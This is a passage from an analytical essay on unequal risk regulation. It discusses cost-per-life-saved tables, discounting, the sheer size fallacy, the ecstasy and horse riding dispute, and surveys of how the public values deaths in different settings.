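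This eliminates the $72 billion figure but not the inequality, since the cost per life saved still ranges from $100,000 to $132 million among the adopted rules alone. Morrall had also marked the status of each rule and reported that the median rejected rule cost $289 million per life saved, compared with $2 million for the median adopted rule. His figures therefore suggest that agencies were already screening out some of the least cost-effective rules.

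The same objection does more damage to the 60,000 figure, because a reallocation can only move money that someone is spending. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls of the kind the EPA would issue, and that the EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs told a Senate committee that she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 measures. They must therefore have counted at least 59 controls that no agency had required as partly in use, so their reallocation would have paid for measures such as mammograms partly with money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that, according to the experts she had consulted, controls might be used to some degree even if the EPA had never issued them. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would voluntarily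 spend so much when most of the benefit goes to other people. She is probably right, but nobody outside the project could tell how much this inflated the total, because Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they had counted as in use.

She also found the same measure listed several times. Radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times among the 185. In the larger study, controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared once at $2.3 million per life-year and once at $51 million, because two analysts reached different estimates. Part of the apparent spread in cost therefore comes from analysts disagreeing about the same rule.

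The dispute over discounting is harder to settle. Morrall reduced the value of future lives by 10 percent for every year of delay, and Tengs and Graham by 5 percent. Car crashes kill at once, but cancers often appear decades after exposure, so discounting hits cancer rules hardest. Heinzerling reports that the arsenic rule's 11.7 lives a year shrank to about 0.35. A reduction of that size corresponds to a delay of about 37 years at Morrall's rate. If one holds the cost of the rule constant and changes only the rate, the arithmetic comes out roughly like this:

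| Discount rate | Lives counted per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.35 | $92.5 million |
| 3 percent | 3.9 | $8 million |
| None | 11.7 | $2.8 million |

At a 10 percent discount rate, the rule looks absurdly expensive. At 3 percent, its cost per life saved is near the top of the range that Morrall found people willing to pay, and without discounting it is well within that range. Heinzerling calculated that all but two of the 44 rules would cost less than $5 million per life saved using the agencies' own risk estimates and no discounting.

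Her case against discounting lives is partly moral. Lives don't earn interest the way money in a bank does, and someone who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, even though a 5 percent discount rate counts it as about a quarter of one. Over long periods the effect becomes extreme, so that at 5 percent, a billion deaths 500 years from now would count for less than one death today.

Morrall had already argued that refusing to discount is absurd too. If costs lose value with time but lives do not, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years is better than one that costs the same and saves 99 now. Tengs relied on a related puzzle, the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Suppose £1 million saves one life today. Invested at 5 percent, it would grow to about £2 million in 14 years and save two lives, and waiting another 14 years would save four. An official who valued present and future lives equally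 would keep waiting and never save anyone. Heinzerling called this argument specious because the price of saving a life may rise and later spending cannot prevent the cancers that this year's pollution causes.

Her reply works for pollution that has to stop now, but an agency choosing between two rules still has to compare early benefits with late ones somehow. Viscusi argues in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that failing to discount produces inconsistencies of its own. Donohue (1999) accepted in *Why We Should Discount the Views of Those Who Discount Discounting* that Heinzerling had found real problems with Morrall's sample and estimates, and that correcting them would cut the number of rules that fail from 22 to 11. But the further cut from 11 to two depended on a discount rate of zero, which he thought exaggerated the rules' merits as much as Morrall had exaggerated their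 faults. He would have accepted a lower but positive rate.

Donohue's position seems the most defensible, partly because 10 percent is so far above the discount rates used later. Whether the arsenic rule wasted money depends almost entirely on the rate. But even without discounting, the rule costs about 28 times as much per life saved as the steering column rule, so the conclusion that it was a much more expensive way to save a life doesn't depend on the rate.

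Finally, Heinzerling objects that the tables leave out most of what environmental rules are for. Toxic chemicals can damage the lungs, the nervous system and fertility, as well as rivers and wildlife. Analysts can usually quantify only cancer deaths, so a rule's other benefits count as nothing. Studies of cancer risk may also understate the danger, since most followed white male workers, who may be less vulnerable than children or the elderly.

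Morrall subtracted savings such as avoided property damage from a rule's cost, and he treated 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as equal to one avoided death. These adjustments work better for accidents, where injuries are recorded, than for a chemical whose effects on the unborn nobody has measured, so they probably widened the gap between safety and cancer rules. Another well-known table has a cruder version of the problem. The law professor Richard Parker, in an article for the Center for American Progress, reported that the economist Robert Hahn had assigned zero benefit to 41 of 136 major rules, including one that protected 3.9 million farm workers from acute pesticide poisoning.

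Morrall also changed some of the agencies' estimates of risk. Where an agency had relied on the highest figure in a range, he used a middle one or the one that seemed most reliable, and in 12 cases he substituted a figure from published research. For a rule on ethylene oxide, for example, he preferred an estimate based on exposed people to one based on laboratory animals. He also lowered many of the agencies' claims about how effective safety rules were, often from 100 percent to 50 percent. These decisions are reasonable, but Parker complained that nobody could check them because Morrall had never named the studies behind them. Morrall has stood by his results, arguing that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. When he extended the table to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001, safety rules still saved lives more cheaply than cancer rules.

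### What the tables can show about neglect

Critics have good grounds for objecting to the phrase "statistical murder", which suggested that bad regulation was killing 60,000 Americans a year. More than half of the lives that Tengs and Graham thought a better allocation would save were in medicine, which includes doctors' advice to patients, and only about 5 percent were in the control of toxic substances. Tengs herself told the Senate that the two studies had not analysed the output of the regulatory system. Her NCPA report did look separately at 139 proposed government regulations. Those in force cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years, and the same money could have saved 211,000. That gain of 117,000 life-years would have been large, but the gain across all 185 measures would have been 638,000.

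Parker also found that two of the 185 measures accounted for two-thirds of the gain of 60,000 lives, and nine for 95 percent. He took this as evidence of a few missed opportunities rather than a generally irrational system. That is a fair reading of the total, but a few very large omissions are also what one would expect if officials and doctors were paying attention to the wrong things.

Parker also objected to the idea of a fixed budget. Factories pay for the filters that the EPA requires, so if the agency withdraws the rule, no official can spend the savings on mammograms. He pointed out that Americans also spent $36 billion a year on lotteries and $92 billion on alcohol, and asked why the money for extra safety should come only from other safety programmes. He concluded that wasteful spending on small risks "isn't killing anyone". Broughel and Viscusi (2017) dispute that conclusion in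 *Death by Regulation*. Regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people have less to spend on their own health and safety, so above a certain cost per life saved a rule can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents. They updated the estimate of that cutoff and compared it with the costs of nine air pollution rules. Their argument does not depend on a fixed budget, but it counts against only very expensive rules. The wide differences in cost below the cutoff are a reason to spend better, but they don't show that the rules cause more deaths than they prevent.

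The tables also consist mostly of forecasts that agencies made before a rule took effect, and these can be badly wrong. In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Alan Carlin, an EPA economist defending cost-benefit analysis against Heinzerling and two co-authors, mentioned a later study of a workplace rule on cotton dust, which found the original estimates of both costs and benefits wrong by a factor of about ten. He conceded that an analysis of vinyl chloride in 1974 might well have counted against a rule that now looks sensible, since industry had overstated the costs and nobody yet knew the full benefits. He still preferred an uncertain estimate to none, provided that it advised the agency and did not bind it. Errors of this size make it hard to rank two rules whose costs per life differ by a factor of three, but they are less likely to change the ranking when the costs differ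 by a factor of a thousand.

For the study of selective attention, the most important gap in such figures is that they do not show which problems a government never took up, as Driesen pointed out. Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, adds that most of the tables also don't show which rules are too weak. The Tengs data are better because they include measures that were available but little used, such as the missing sickle cell tests, but a measure can appear there only if someone has studied it. Most federal rules do not come with numerical estimates of costs or benefits, according to McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020) in *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*. The rules that do have them are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

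The government has produced similar rankings. OMB published a table of 50 risk-reducing rules with the 1992 budget, based largely on analyses from the 1970s and 1980s, with costs ranging from several hundred thousand to billions of dollars per life saved. About a decade later it published a table of ten rules from 1995 to 2000, ranked by cost per life-year. Its stated aim for the second table was more modest than that of most people who quote these rankings. It wanted to illustrate how methods had changed and what problems such tables raise.

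### Hansson's objection to a single standard

Even a table with no errors would not settle whether unequal costs are a fault. Hansson thinks the demand for equality is a mistake. One of his seven myths of risk is that all sectors of society should decide on risk-reducing measures by the same standards. He calls this the "technocratic dream", in which analysts calculate the risks from traffic, workplaces, chemicals and disease by one method, and governments then distribute money to minimize the total risk.

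Hansson objects that decisions about risk are always part of larger decisions. A lower speed limit affects how a town grows and how people get to work. Breast screening has social and psychological effects, and its place depends on how a country organises preventive medicine. Safety at work is tied to labour law and to who controls the workplace. Each sector has its own concerns, its own ways of making decisions, and its own people who are entitled to take part. A single calculation for all sectors would override these differences, and Hansson considers it incompatible with democracy as we know it.

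Someone who accepts the equal-cost argument can agree with much of this. The argument shows how to save the most life-years, but not that a government should want nothing else. If a safety rule at work also gives employees a say over dangerous machinery, the extra cost may buy something worth having. Fairness and fear may also justify paying more to reduce some risks than others. Such claims are easier to make than to test, but a cost figure helps. If one rule costs 28 times as much per life as another, its defenders can be asked what else it achieves and whether that is worth the difference. Hansson's argument is a strong objection to basing the decision on the calculation alone, but it gives no reason to avoid doing the calculation. Without it, nobody would know how many lives are lost by pursuing a sector's other aims.

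Hansson is right, though, that a common standard is more natural within a sector than across sectors. In an example from Morrall, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for safety at work, proposed a rule to prevent grain dust explosions, at an average cost of $2.8 million per life saved. OSHA itself estimated that most of the saved lives would be at large export elevators, while most of the cost would fall on small country ones. Labour law and democratic procedure are the same for both kinds of elevator. Someone defending equal treatment would need another reason, perhaps that a worker at a small elevator deserves the same protection.

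### Scoring strictness instead of cost

Another way to measure unequal regulation is to hold the risk constant and compare governments. Researchers have mostly compared the United States and Europe, to test the common belief that Europeans are more precautionary, meaning that they act earlier or more strictly against dangers that science has not yet proved. The belief rests on a few famous disputes, such as those over hormones in beef and genetically modified crops, which Europe restricted when the United States did not. But the United States was more precautionary in other cases, such as its limits on blood donations by people who had lived in Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease, so the conclusion depends on the choice of examples.

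Brendon Swedlow, Jonathan Wiener, James Hammitt and colleagues dealt with this by sampling. They listed nearly 3,000 risks that had come up in the literature in the United States and Europe, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether the American or the European rules on each risk were stricter. Swedlow and colleagues explained in a 2009 article how such a sample could also help researchers choose representative cases for close study. The results of the comparison appear with detailed case studies in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener and others.

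Averaged over the 100 risks, the United States and Europe did not differ significantly in strictness. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States from about 1990, but the most common pattern for an individual risk was no change in which side was stricter. The book concludes that both apply precaution selectively, to particular risks, and that neither is more cautious in general. This fits the British comparison of nine systems of risk control.

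Unlike the cost tables, the method needs no price for a life or discount rate, and its random sampling makes it much harder to choose convenient examples. It also rules out one explanation for unequal treatment. If Europe restricts a chemical and the United States doesn't, the chemical's toxicity can't explain the difference, although the number of people exposed to it might.

But a score of relative strictness does not show which side is right. Europe would get the same score whether it was protecting its citizens from a real danger or wasting their money on an imaginary one. A plain average also gives a rarely used chemical the same weight as tobacco. The scores compare the strictness of rules, which can differ from what inspectors enforce. Because each score is relative, it would be the same whether both governments ignored a risk such as indoor radon or regulated it equally strictly.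 The data also stop in 2004, two years before the European Union adopted REACH, its main law on chemicals, so they cannot show whether the shift towards European strictness continued.

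## When two risks are comparable

A table of costs per life saved counts a death on the roads and a death from factory smoke as the same loss. People who defend unequal rules often reject that assumption. They may say that drivers choose to drive, whereas the factory's neighbours did not choose to breathe its smoke. Whether this justifies the difference in rules depends on what two risks must have in common to count as comparable. Many people who argue about risk compare only the size of the risks and do not address that question.

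### The sheer size fallacy

Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, described ten errors that turn up in public debates. One of the commonest goes like this:

- X is accepted.
- Y is a smaller risk than X.
- Therefore Y should be accepted.

A company commits what Sven Ove Hansson called the sheer size fallacy when it says that people must accept traces of its chemical because lightning is more likely to kill them.

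Nobody can choose between the chemical and lightning, because refusing the chemical doesn't change the risk from lightning. Hansson argued that a risk comparison can guide a decision directly only if the things compared are alternatives in that decision. An official deciding whether to allow a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides and with ways of protecting the crop without pesticides.

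Calling a risk "accepted" also obscures why people live with it. They put up with lightning because they can't stop it. When they do choose a risk, they choose it together with its benefits, as a commuter accepts the danger of the road to get to work. The same danger would be unacceptable if it came from a neighbour burning plastic in his garden, because the commuter would get nothing in return.

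If the argument justified one risk, it would justify any number of them. Suppose lightning kills one person in ten million each year, and a company uses this to defend a chemical that is slightly less dangerous. Ten thousand companies could make the same argument. Someone exposed to all their chemicals would face a yearly risk of death of nearly one in a thousand, about 17 times the risk of dying on Britain's roads in the early 2000s.

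Hansson also listed the converse fallacy, that Y should be rejected because it is a larger risk than X, which people already reject. Major surgery is far more dangerous than most food additives that governments have banned, but that is no reason to ban surgery.

### A version that holds

The argument becomes valid if the two risks differ only in size. Suppose a farmer can use either of two sprays. Both protect the same crop at the same price and expose the same workers, but one poisons ten workers a year and the other poisons two, and the injuries are equally serious. If the more dangerous spray is acceptable, so is the safer one. The farmer might still be wrong to use the safer spray, since a net over the crop might work as well and poison nobody.

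Regulators often write separate rules for separate activities, and someone then asks whether the activities are like cases. Two activities are like cases if their expected harm is similar and there is no relevant difference between them. They don't have to be alternatives to each other or match in every respect. Whether a difference is relevant depends on the purpose of the rule. Alcohol and sleeping pills are like cases for a law against driving while impaired, but not for a law about who may sell them, because the pills treat an illness and a doctor may need to check that they are suitable.

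The figures also have to measure the same thing, and fewer deaths don't always mean less danger. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006), in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, borrows an example from the geographer John Adams. Cars kill fewer child pedestrians in Britain than they did in the 1950s, but Adams attributed this to parents keeping their children away from roads they think are too dangerous. Deaths per child may therefore have fallen while the danger of each crossing rose.

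### Differences that may matter

The most familiar reason given for treating equally large risks differently is consent. Hansson proposed that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and that this right should normally be overridden only in the exposed person's own interest. A mountaineer and a villager living below a badly maintained dam may have the same chance of dying this year, but only the villager can demand an explanation from someone else. Taken strictly, the right would seem to rule out driving, since every car endangers pedestrians, though Hansson could answer that pedestrians also gain from ambulances and deliveries. Consent also comes in degrees. A worker may take a dangerous job because there is no other, and many smokers started as teenagers.

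Whether two risks are comparable also depends on who benefits. Hansson noticed that mainstream economists are reluctant to support taking money from a rich person to benefit a poor one without the rich person's agreement, on the grounds that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. Standard risk analysis, however, allows rich people to expose a poor person to pollution against her will if they gain enough from it. Someone who accepts both practices needs to explain why gains can cancel losses in one case but not in the other. If the people at risk also get the benefits, they can weigh the two for themselves, which gives a regulator a reason to be more lenient.

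People easily confuse control over a risk with consent to it. In Wolff's example, a driver and an air passenger both chose to travel, but the driver can still slow down or stop, while the passenger depends entirely on other people. A rule adds less protection where people can protect themselves. However, drivers tend to overrate their skill, and skill does little to protect them when a drunk driver hits them from behind.

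Most people think the age of those at risk matters. Children can't give meaningful consent to many risks, and they have more years to lose. The law professor Gregory Keating points out in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) that the American law on pesticide residues in food requires an extra margin of safety for infants and children. The economists Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked over 3,000 people to choose between hypothetical programmes that would save people of different ages. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. A 20-year-old has less than three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so counting life-years does not fully capture this preference.

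Some people think a disaster that kills many at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals or leave a village without a generation of children. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also counts the damage a disaster may do to trust in government, and the railway industry has placed a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents. On the other side, dying alongside others is no worse for the person who dies, and families who lose someone in a small accident grieve just as much.

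Unlike the other candidates, uncertainty and the possibility of growth affect the estimate of the risk itself. The number of people who will drown in the bath next year is easy to predict from past years, but a new disease may kill ten people this year and a million the next. Two hazards with equal death tolls so far can therefore have very different expected harms, and treating them differently reflects a more accurate estimate of the risk. If nobody knows the probabilities, there may be no reliable estimate of expected harm to compare. Hansson argues that even when experts offer a figure, the chance that they are wrong may be a large part of the risk as the public sees it.

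Finally, risks can differ in how much someone is to blame for them. Wolff imagines house fires that start because rodents gnaw through wires, because an electrician was careless, or because of arson. The deaths are equally terrible, but a society may want to stop the arsonists first, even if inspecting the wiring would save more lives. He distinguishes four kinds of culpable behaviour, from malice (meaning to cause harm) through recklessness and negligence to incompetence. Whether blame is relevant again depends on the rule's purpose. The criminal law exists partly to condemn wrongdoing, so there is good reason for it to treat arson as special. Blame matters much less in a building code meant to prevent deaths.

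### Ecstasy and horse riding

In January 2009 the psychiatrist David Nutt compared horse riding with ecstasy in *Equasy*. The paper described riding as a harmful addiction, "equine addiction syndrome", that Britain's drug laws overlooked. Riding caused a serious injury about once in every 350 exposures and was associated with more than 100 road accidents a year, and divorce courts had accepted that people were dependent on it. Nutt suggested that the government's advisers might recommend treating it as a class A drug, the category for the most harmful. Ecstasy caused acute harm about once in every 10,000 exposures, making it roughly 30 times safer per occasion, but it was in class A, and possessing it could bring seven years in prison.

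Nutt was the chairman of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on these categories. The Daily Telegraph's *Ecstasy 'no more dangerous than horse riding'* (2009) reported that campaigners wanted him to resign. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, telephoned him and demanded an apology. One scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Ecstasy report sparks controversy in Britain* asked whether researchers who raised concerns about food safety or nuclear waste could now expect the same treatment. According to Prospect's *The ecstasy and the agony* (2009), Nutt had wanted a debate about how the government deals with risk, and didn't get one. In February 2009 his council recommended moving ecstasy to class B, but the government refused. The next Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt in October after a dispute that was mostly about cannabis.

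Nutt later recalled Smith telling him that he could not compare the harms of a legal activity with those of an illegal one. When he asked why ecstasy was illegal, she said it was harmful. If his account is accurate, her argument was circular. An activity's current legal status can't be a relevant difference when the question is how the law should treat it.

Other differences between riding and taking ecstasy deserve more attention. Riders and ecstasy users mostly choose their risk, and both take it for pleasure, though riding also provides exercise and jobs. If anything, age is a reason for more concern about riding, since many riders are children. Riders have more control because they can take lessons and wear a helmet, while someone who buys a pill from a dealer can't tell what is in it, partly because of the ban. Nutt's figure for acute harm also leaves out slow damage, such as possible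 effects on memory, for which the evidence was uncertain.

The best reason for treating ecstasy and horse riding differently is that cheap, legal ecstasy might attract many more users. Few people will take up riding however lenient the law is, because it is expensive and needs a horse. The present number of ecstasy injuries also partly reflects the ban. A drug 30 times safer per occasion would do as much acute harm in total as riding if people took it 30 times as often as they rode.

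Nutt's comparison casts doubt on the claim that ecstasy belongs in class A because taking it is so dangerous, but it does not show that the government should legalise the drug. Inferring that from the figures alone would be the sheer size fallacy. A minister could defend the classification by predicting what would happen if the penalties were lower, but that would be a different argument needing its own evidence.

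### Terrorism, bathtubs and a new virus

According to a 2016 profile in *The Atlantic*, President Obama often reminded his staff that terrorism killed far fewer Americans than handguns, car accidents and falls in bathtubs. Several hundred people drown in American bathtubs every year. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, or about 150 a year averaged over the following 20 years, and other attacks on American soil add little to that average.

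Slipping in the bath and being killed by terrorists differ in nearly every way that might justify treating two risks unequally. People run their own baths and can buy a mat to avoid slipping, while terrorists are malicious and can kill many people at once. Wolff suspects that no government could justify what it spends on preventing terrorism, or on catching murderers, if it counted only the lives saved at about £1 million each. He explains the spending by saying that people regard malice as especially bad and that malicious people make the future hard to predict. If a few arsonists are at large, for example, nobody can calculate next year's fires from last year's.

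The unpredictability is the stronger reason. Unlike bathtub accidents, terrorism involves people who look for weaknesses in airport security and may try to obtain a nuclear weapon. Spending on prevention may also partly explain why terrorism kills so few people. The death toll so far is therefore a poor measure of the risk, but this doesn't show that any particular security measure is worth its cost. Fear of terrorism can also cause deaths. Sunstein notes that after the 2001 attacks many people drove instead of flying, partly out of fear and partly because flying had become less convenient. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on American roads in the following year as a result.

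The comparison between COVID-19 and influenza shows how ignoring growth can mislead. On 9 March 2020 President Trump pointed out on Twitter that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before without anything shutting down, while the new virus had killed 22. Both numbers were right, but deaths from the virus were doubling about every three days, and at that rate 22 deaths become more than 22,000 in a month. The actual count a month later was about 15,000, and by the end of the year the virus had killed about 350,000 Americans. The yearly toll from flu varies, but existing immunity and vaccines limit it, and decades of records show its usual range.

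In March 2020 nobody knew what proportion of people infected with Covid-19 would die. Some people thought this was a reason to wait for better data, which Hansson would call the delay fallacy. More information is nearly always on the way, so this argument can be used to postpone almost any decision while the problem gets worse. Someone who thought the virus would most likely be no worse than flu still had a reason to act early, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. The comparison with flu became more reasonable once most people had been vaccinated or infected, so two risks that are not comparable in one year may become comparable a few years later.

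### Wolff on the purpose of safety rules

Wolff's paper mainly examines what he calls the irrationality argument, the claim that it is irrational to pay far more per life saved in one field than in another. His main example is British rail safety. The industry spent about £585 million on equipment that makes trains less likely to collide after one passes a red signal, at a cost of £5 million to £20 million per life saved. A more reliable system under discussion would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million per passenger's life saved. At the time, about six passengers a year died in rail accidents, while about 3,500 people died on the roads.

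Wolff accepts that the money already spent on the railways could perhaps have saved ten times as many lives on the roads. But he thinks this makes the spending irrational only if saving lives is the sole aim of safety policy. A government might also want to reduce people's fear. One objection is that it should calm exaggerated fears with accurate information, which is cheaper than new signals. Wolff answers that information campaigns are expensive and rarely change much, partly because people distrust almost anyone who might run one. Spending a fortune on nearly useless safety devices might therefore be the most cost-effective way to reassure the public. Life jackets on planes may be an example, since he doubts that one has recently saved anyone on an ordinary commercial flight.

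Spending public money on the risks that frighten people most has a serious weakness, because it gives campaigners and companies a reason to frighten people. An expensive new safety device may also convince passengers that there was something to fear. The people who would have survived if the money had gone to road safety have a stronger claim on it than passengers who want to feel safer, unless the fear is severe and widespread.

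Wolff's main proposal is that a description of a risk should include its cause as well as its probability and severity. He asks the reader to imagine two derailments, one caused by poor track maintenance and the other by a car that bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and lands on the line. Both could be equally likely and kill the same number of people, and passengers might fear them equally. But people would blame the railway much more for the first, and even those who never travel by train might demand that it spend more on safety.

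Shame works in a similar way. A company may spend more than the law requires because it doesn't want an accident on its own premises, although it knows accidents will happen somewhere. Its regulator has the same motive and cannot order it to give the money to the health service instead. Citizens may be ashamed that trains still crash in a rich country, even if crashes are very rare.

Wolff uses fear, blame and shame to describe how people think about safety, and he takes no position on whether they should think this way. A feature that explains why people treat two risks differently may not justify doing so. Shame seems a poor justification, since sparing a minister embarrassment protects nobody. Blame is a better one, at least for deliberate harm, because catching an arsonist prevents fires and also upholds a law that people have a right to see enforced.

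### Keating on safety and comfort

Keating goes further than Wolff and defends unequal treatment on moral grounds. Cost-benefit analysis assumes that a rational person would always trade one good for another at some rate, including a little safety for a little comfort or profit. Keating rejects this for serious physical harm, because death, disability and disease take away the basic abilities a person needs to do anything else. Few benefits add comparable abilities, so a large amount of convenience for other people does not make up for one person losing their legs.

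Like Hansson, he objects to adding up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. Someone can sensibly give up a limb to save their own life, but when one person's gain endangers another, the question is what they owe each other, and adding up the gains and losses doesn't settle that.

According to Keating, two kinds of American rule reflect this view. Some laws require regulators to reduce a risk to a safe level, where no significant risk of devastating injury remains, whatever the cost. Others require them to reduce significant risks as far as is feasible, meaning without threatening the long-term health of the regulated activity. Both can require more protection than cost-benefit analysis would.

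On Keating's view, whether two risks are comparable also depends on the kind of benefit each one is taken for. Suppose an ambulance on its way to a heart attack and a motorist late for dinner drive down the same street at the same speed, so each has the same chance of hitting a pedestrian. The ambulance driver endangers one person to protect another from a similar harm, while the motorist does it to save a few minutes. Keating holds that saving a few minutes is the wrong kind of benefit to justify a significant danger to someone else's life.

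The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom Keating quotes, argue that no theory of well-being justifies the feasibility standard. One problem is that the standard makes protection depend on an industry's finances. A profitable industry can afford more precautions than a struggling one, so two workers who face the same danger may get different protection.

Everyday risks are another difficulty for Keating's feasibility standard. Wolff observes that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would nearly eliminate fatal road accidents, but nobody would take the proposal seriously. Keating can reply that such a limit would destroy driving as a useful activity, which the standard does not require. But a limit of 40 miles an hour on motorways would not destroy driving, and most people would reject that too. Either the risk of driving at 70 is too small to be significant, or people are willing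 to trade some safety for convenience. Keating's argument seems strongest where a few people bear a large risk for other people's comfort, and weakest where nearly everyone bears a small risk and shares the benefit.

### How much inequality the public wants

Philosophers can argue that consent or blame justifies spending more to prevent some deaths than others. To find out whether the public agrees, economists have asked people how many deaths would have to be prevented in one setting to be as good as preventing one in another. The standard British measure, the value of preventing a fatality, makes their results easier to interpret. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own chance of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is £2 million.

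After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground began a research programme that covered the value of safety. The main survey, in early 1994, brought together 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) concluded that people valued preventing a death on the Underground substantially more than preventing one on the roads. They attributed the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a large accident.

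*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that two-thirds of the participants disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Asked to choose between schemes that would prevent the same number of deaths, 46 percent preferred to prevent small accidents and 23 percent preferred to prevent large ones. Some doubted that spending could do much about large accidents, because their causes are so hard to predict. When the choice was between preventing Underground accidents and preventing road accidents, 41 percent preferred the Underground scheme, 15 percent preferred the road scheme, and 44 percent thought the two equally good.

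The researchers then asked people who preferred one scheme how many more deaths the other would have to prevent for them to think it just as good. On average, their answers implied that an Underground death was 1.51 times as important as a road death, but this average is misleading. Suppose one person thinks Underground deaths are twice as important as road deaths and another thinks the opposite, so together they favour neither. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which seems to give Underground deaths extra weight, but calculating the ratios the other way round gives road deaths the same extra weight.

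The researchers later adopted a better method. They gave each person's preferred setting a score of 1, gave the other setting the corresponding fraction, and compared the average scores. In the example, both settings average 0.75, so there is no premium. This method reduced the Underground figure to 1.16, which the researchers no longer regarded as a real difference.

Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), in *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, asked similar questions about railways, fires at home and fires in public places. The 130 people they studied in England and Wales in 1998 valued safety in all three settings less than road safety, with rail safety at 0.83 times the road value. Only 20 percent thought the possibility of a large accident was a good reason to give rail priority. Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that people took into account how unlikely they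 were to die in a rail accident, and that this outweighed any dread. Soon after the study, the Ladbroke Grove rail crash near London killed 31 people, and the researchers ran a second study to see whether the publicity had changed people's views. Since 2003 Britain has used the same value for preventing a death on the roads and on the railways.

Blame had a clearer effect in a later study, *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010). People placed a higher value on preventing deaths due to a failure of the rail system than on preventing deaths due to an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

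American evidence points to somewhat larger differences. For *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, Subramanian and Cropper (2000) interviewed 1,013 adults by telephone in late 1993. Interviewers asked which of two programmes, one environmental and the other a different health or safety measure, would be better for society if both cost the same and saved the same number of lives. Between 54 and 72 percent chose the environmental programme, depending on the pair. The interviewers then varied the number of lives saved to estimate the ratio of lives saved at which the median person would be indifferent.

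| Study | Comparison | Value of a life saved in the first setting relative to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Jones-Lee and Loomes | Underground and road | 1.51, later recalculated as 1.16 |
| Jones-Lee and Loomes | Large and small Underground accidents | 0.98, later recalculated as 0.79 |
| Chilton and colleagues | Rail and road | 0.83 |
| Subramanian and Cropper | Car emission controls and passenger airbags | 0.83 |
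| Subramanian and Cropper | Drinking water treatment and colon cancer screening | 1.07 |
| Subramanian and Cropper | Industrial air pollution controls and smoking education | 1.59 |
| Subramanian and Cropper | Ban on pesticides on fruit and radon control in homes | 2.13 |

The largest ratio is a little over two, but actual spending is far more unequal. Subramanian and Cropper cite estimates of about $650,000 per life saved for a programme to reduce radon in homes, and often tens of millions for eliminating pesticide residues from food. They think the main reason is that no one has to compare the two. Legislators vote openly on taxes for public health programmes, while the cost of environmental rules falls on companies and their customers, who may not notice it.

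People's reasons also differed from what the theory of consent would predict. Interviewees blamed those at risk much more in some cases than in others, but this did not significantly affect their choices. How easily people could avoid the risk had only a small effect. The seriousness of the problem and whether the programme would work mattered far more.

The ratios are rough. Many respondents seemed to notice which programme saved more lives but not how many more. More than half of those who chose an air pollution programme had also thought of other benefits, such as cleaner air, so part of the premium is unrelated to how people die. The median also doesn't show the extreme views of a large minority. In three of the six pairs, between 20 and 30 percent still preferred the environmental programme when the alternative would save 100 times as many lives. If those people are unusually active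 in politics, regulation might follow their preferences instead of the median voter's. Subramanian and Cropper found this less convincing than the explanation based on hidden costs.

### Errors or values

Sunstein regards much of the public's demand for unequal protection as a mistake, because people neglect probabilities and ask whether they are "safe" when safety is a matter of degree. A government that writes such mistakes into its rules will let some people die needlessly. Slovic argued from his research on dread that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they consider fairness, consent and the effects on future generations, which a count of expected deaths leaves out.

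In 2006 Slovic, the law professor Dan Kahan and two others criticised Sunstein in the *Harvard Law Review*. They argued that people's fears express their view of a good society. Those who value equality and solidarity tend to worry about gun accidents and shootings, while those who value self-reliance worry more about being unarmed when attacked. On this view, a dispute over gun control is largely a dispute about how to live, and officials who treat one side's fears as a statistical error are overriding citizens' values without admitting it. Sunstein replied that people who fear the wrong things because others in their group do are still wrong about the facts, and that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their mistakes.

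Both sides agree that values should count, so they mainly disagree about how many of the public's fears express values. One way to find out is to give people the facts and see whether they still want unequal protection. Wolff reports a British survey in which about 1,000 people estimated how many passengers die in rail accidents each year. Their average answer, excluding extreme ones, was 99, when the true figure was about six. When asked to compare equal numbers of deaths, people gave rail no clear priority over roads. Much of the demand for safer trains therefore probably came from a false belief about the number of deaths.

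The American preference for environmental programmes is easier to defend, because it persisted when interviewers said that the costs and lives saved were equal. It may well reflect something people value, such as clean air. The minority who ignored a hundredfold difference in lives saved are harder to interpret. Some may have been deeply committed to controlling pollution, while others may not have taken in the number, like the people in the electric shock experiment who ignored the odds.

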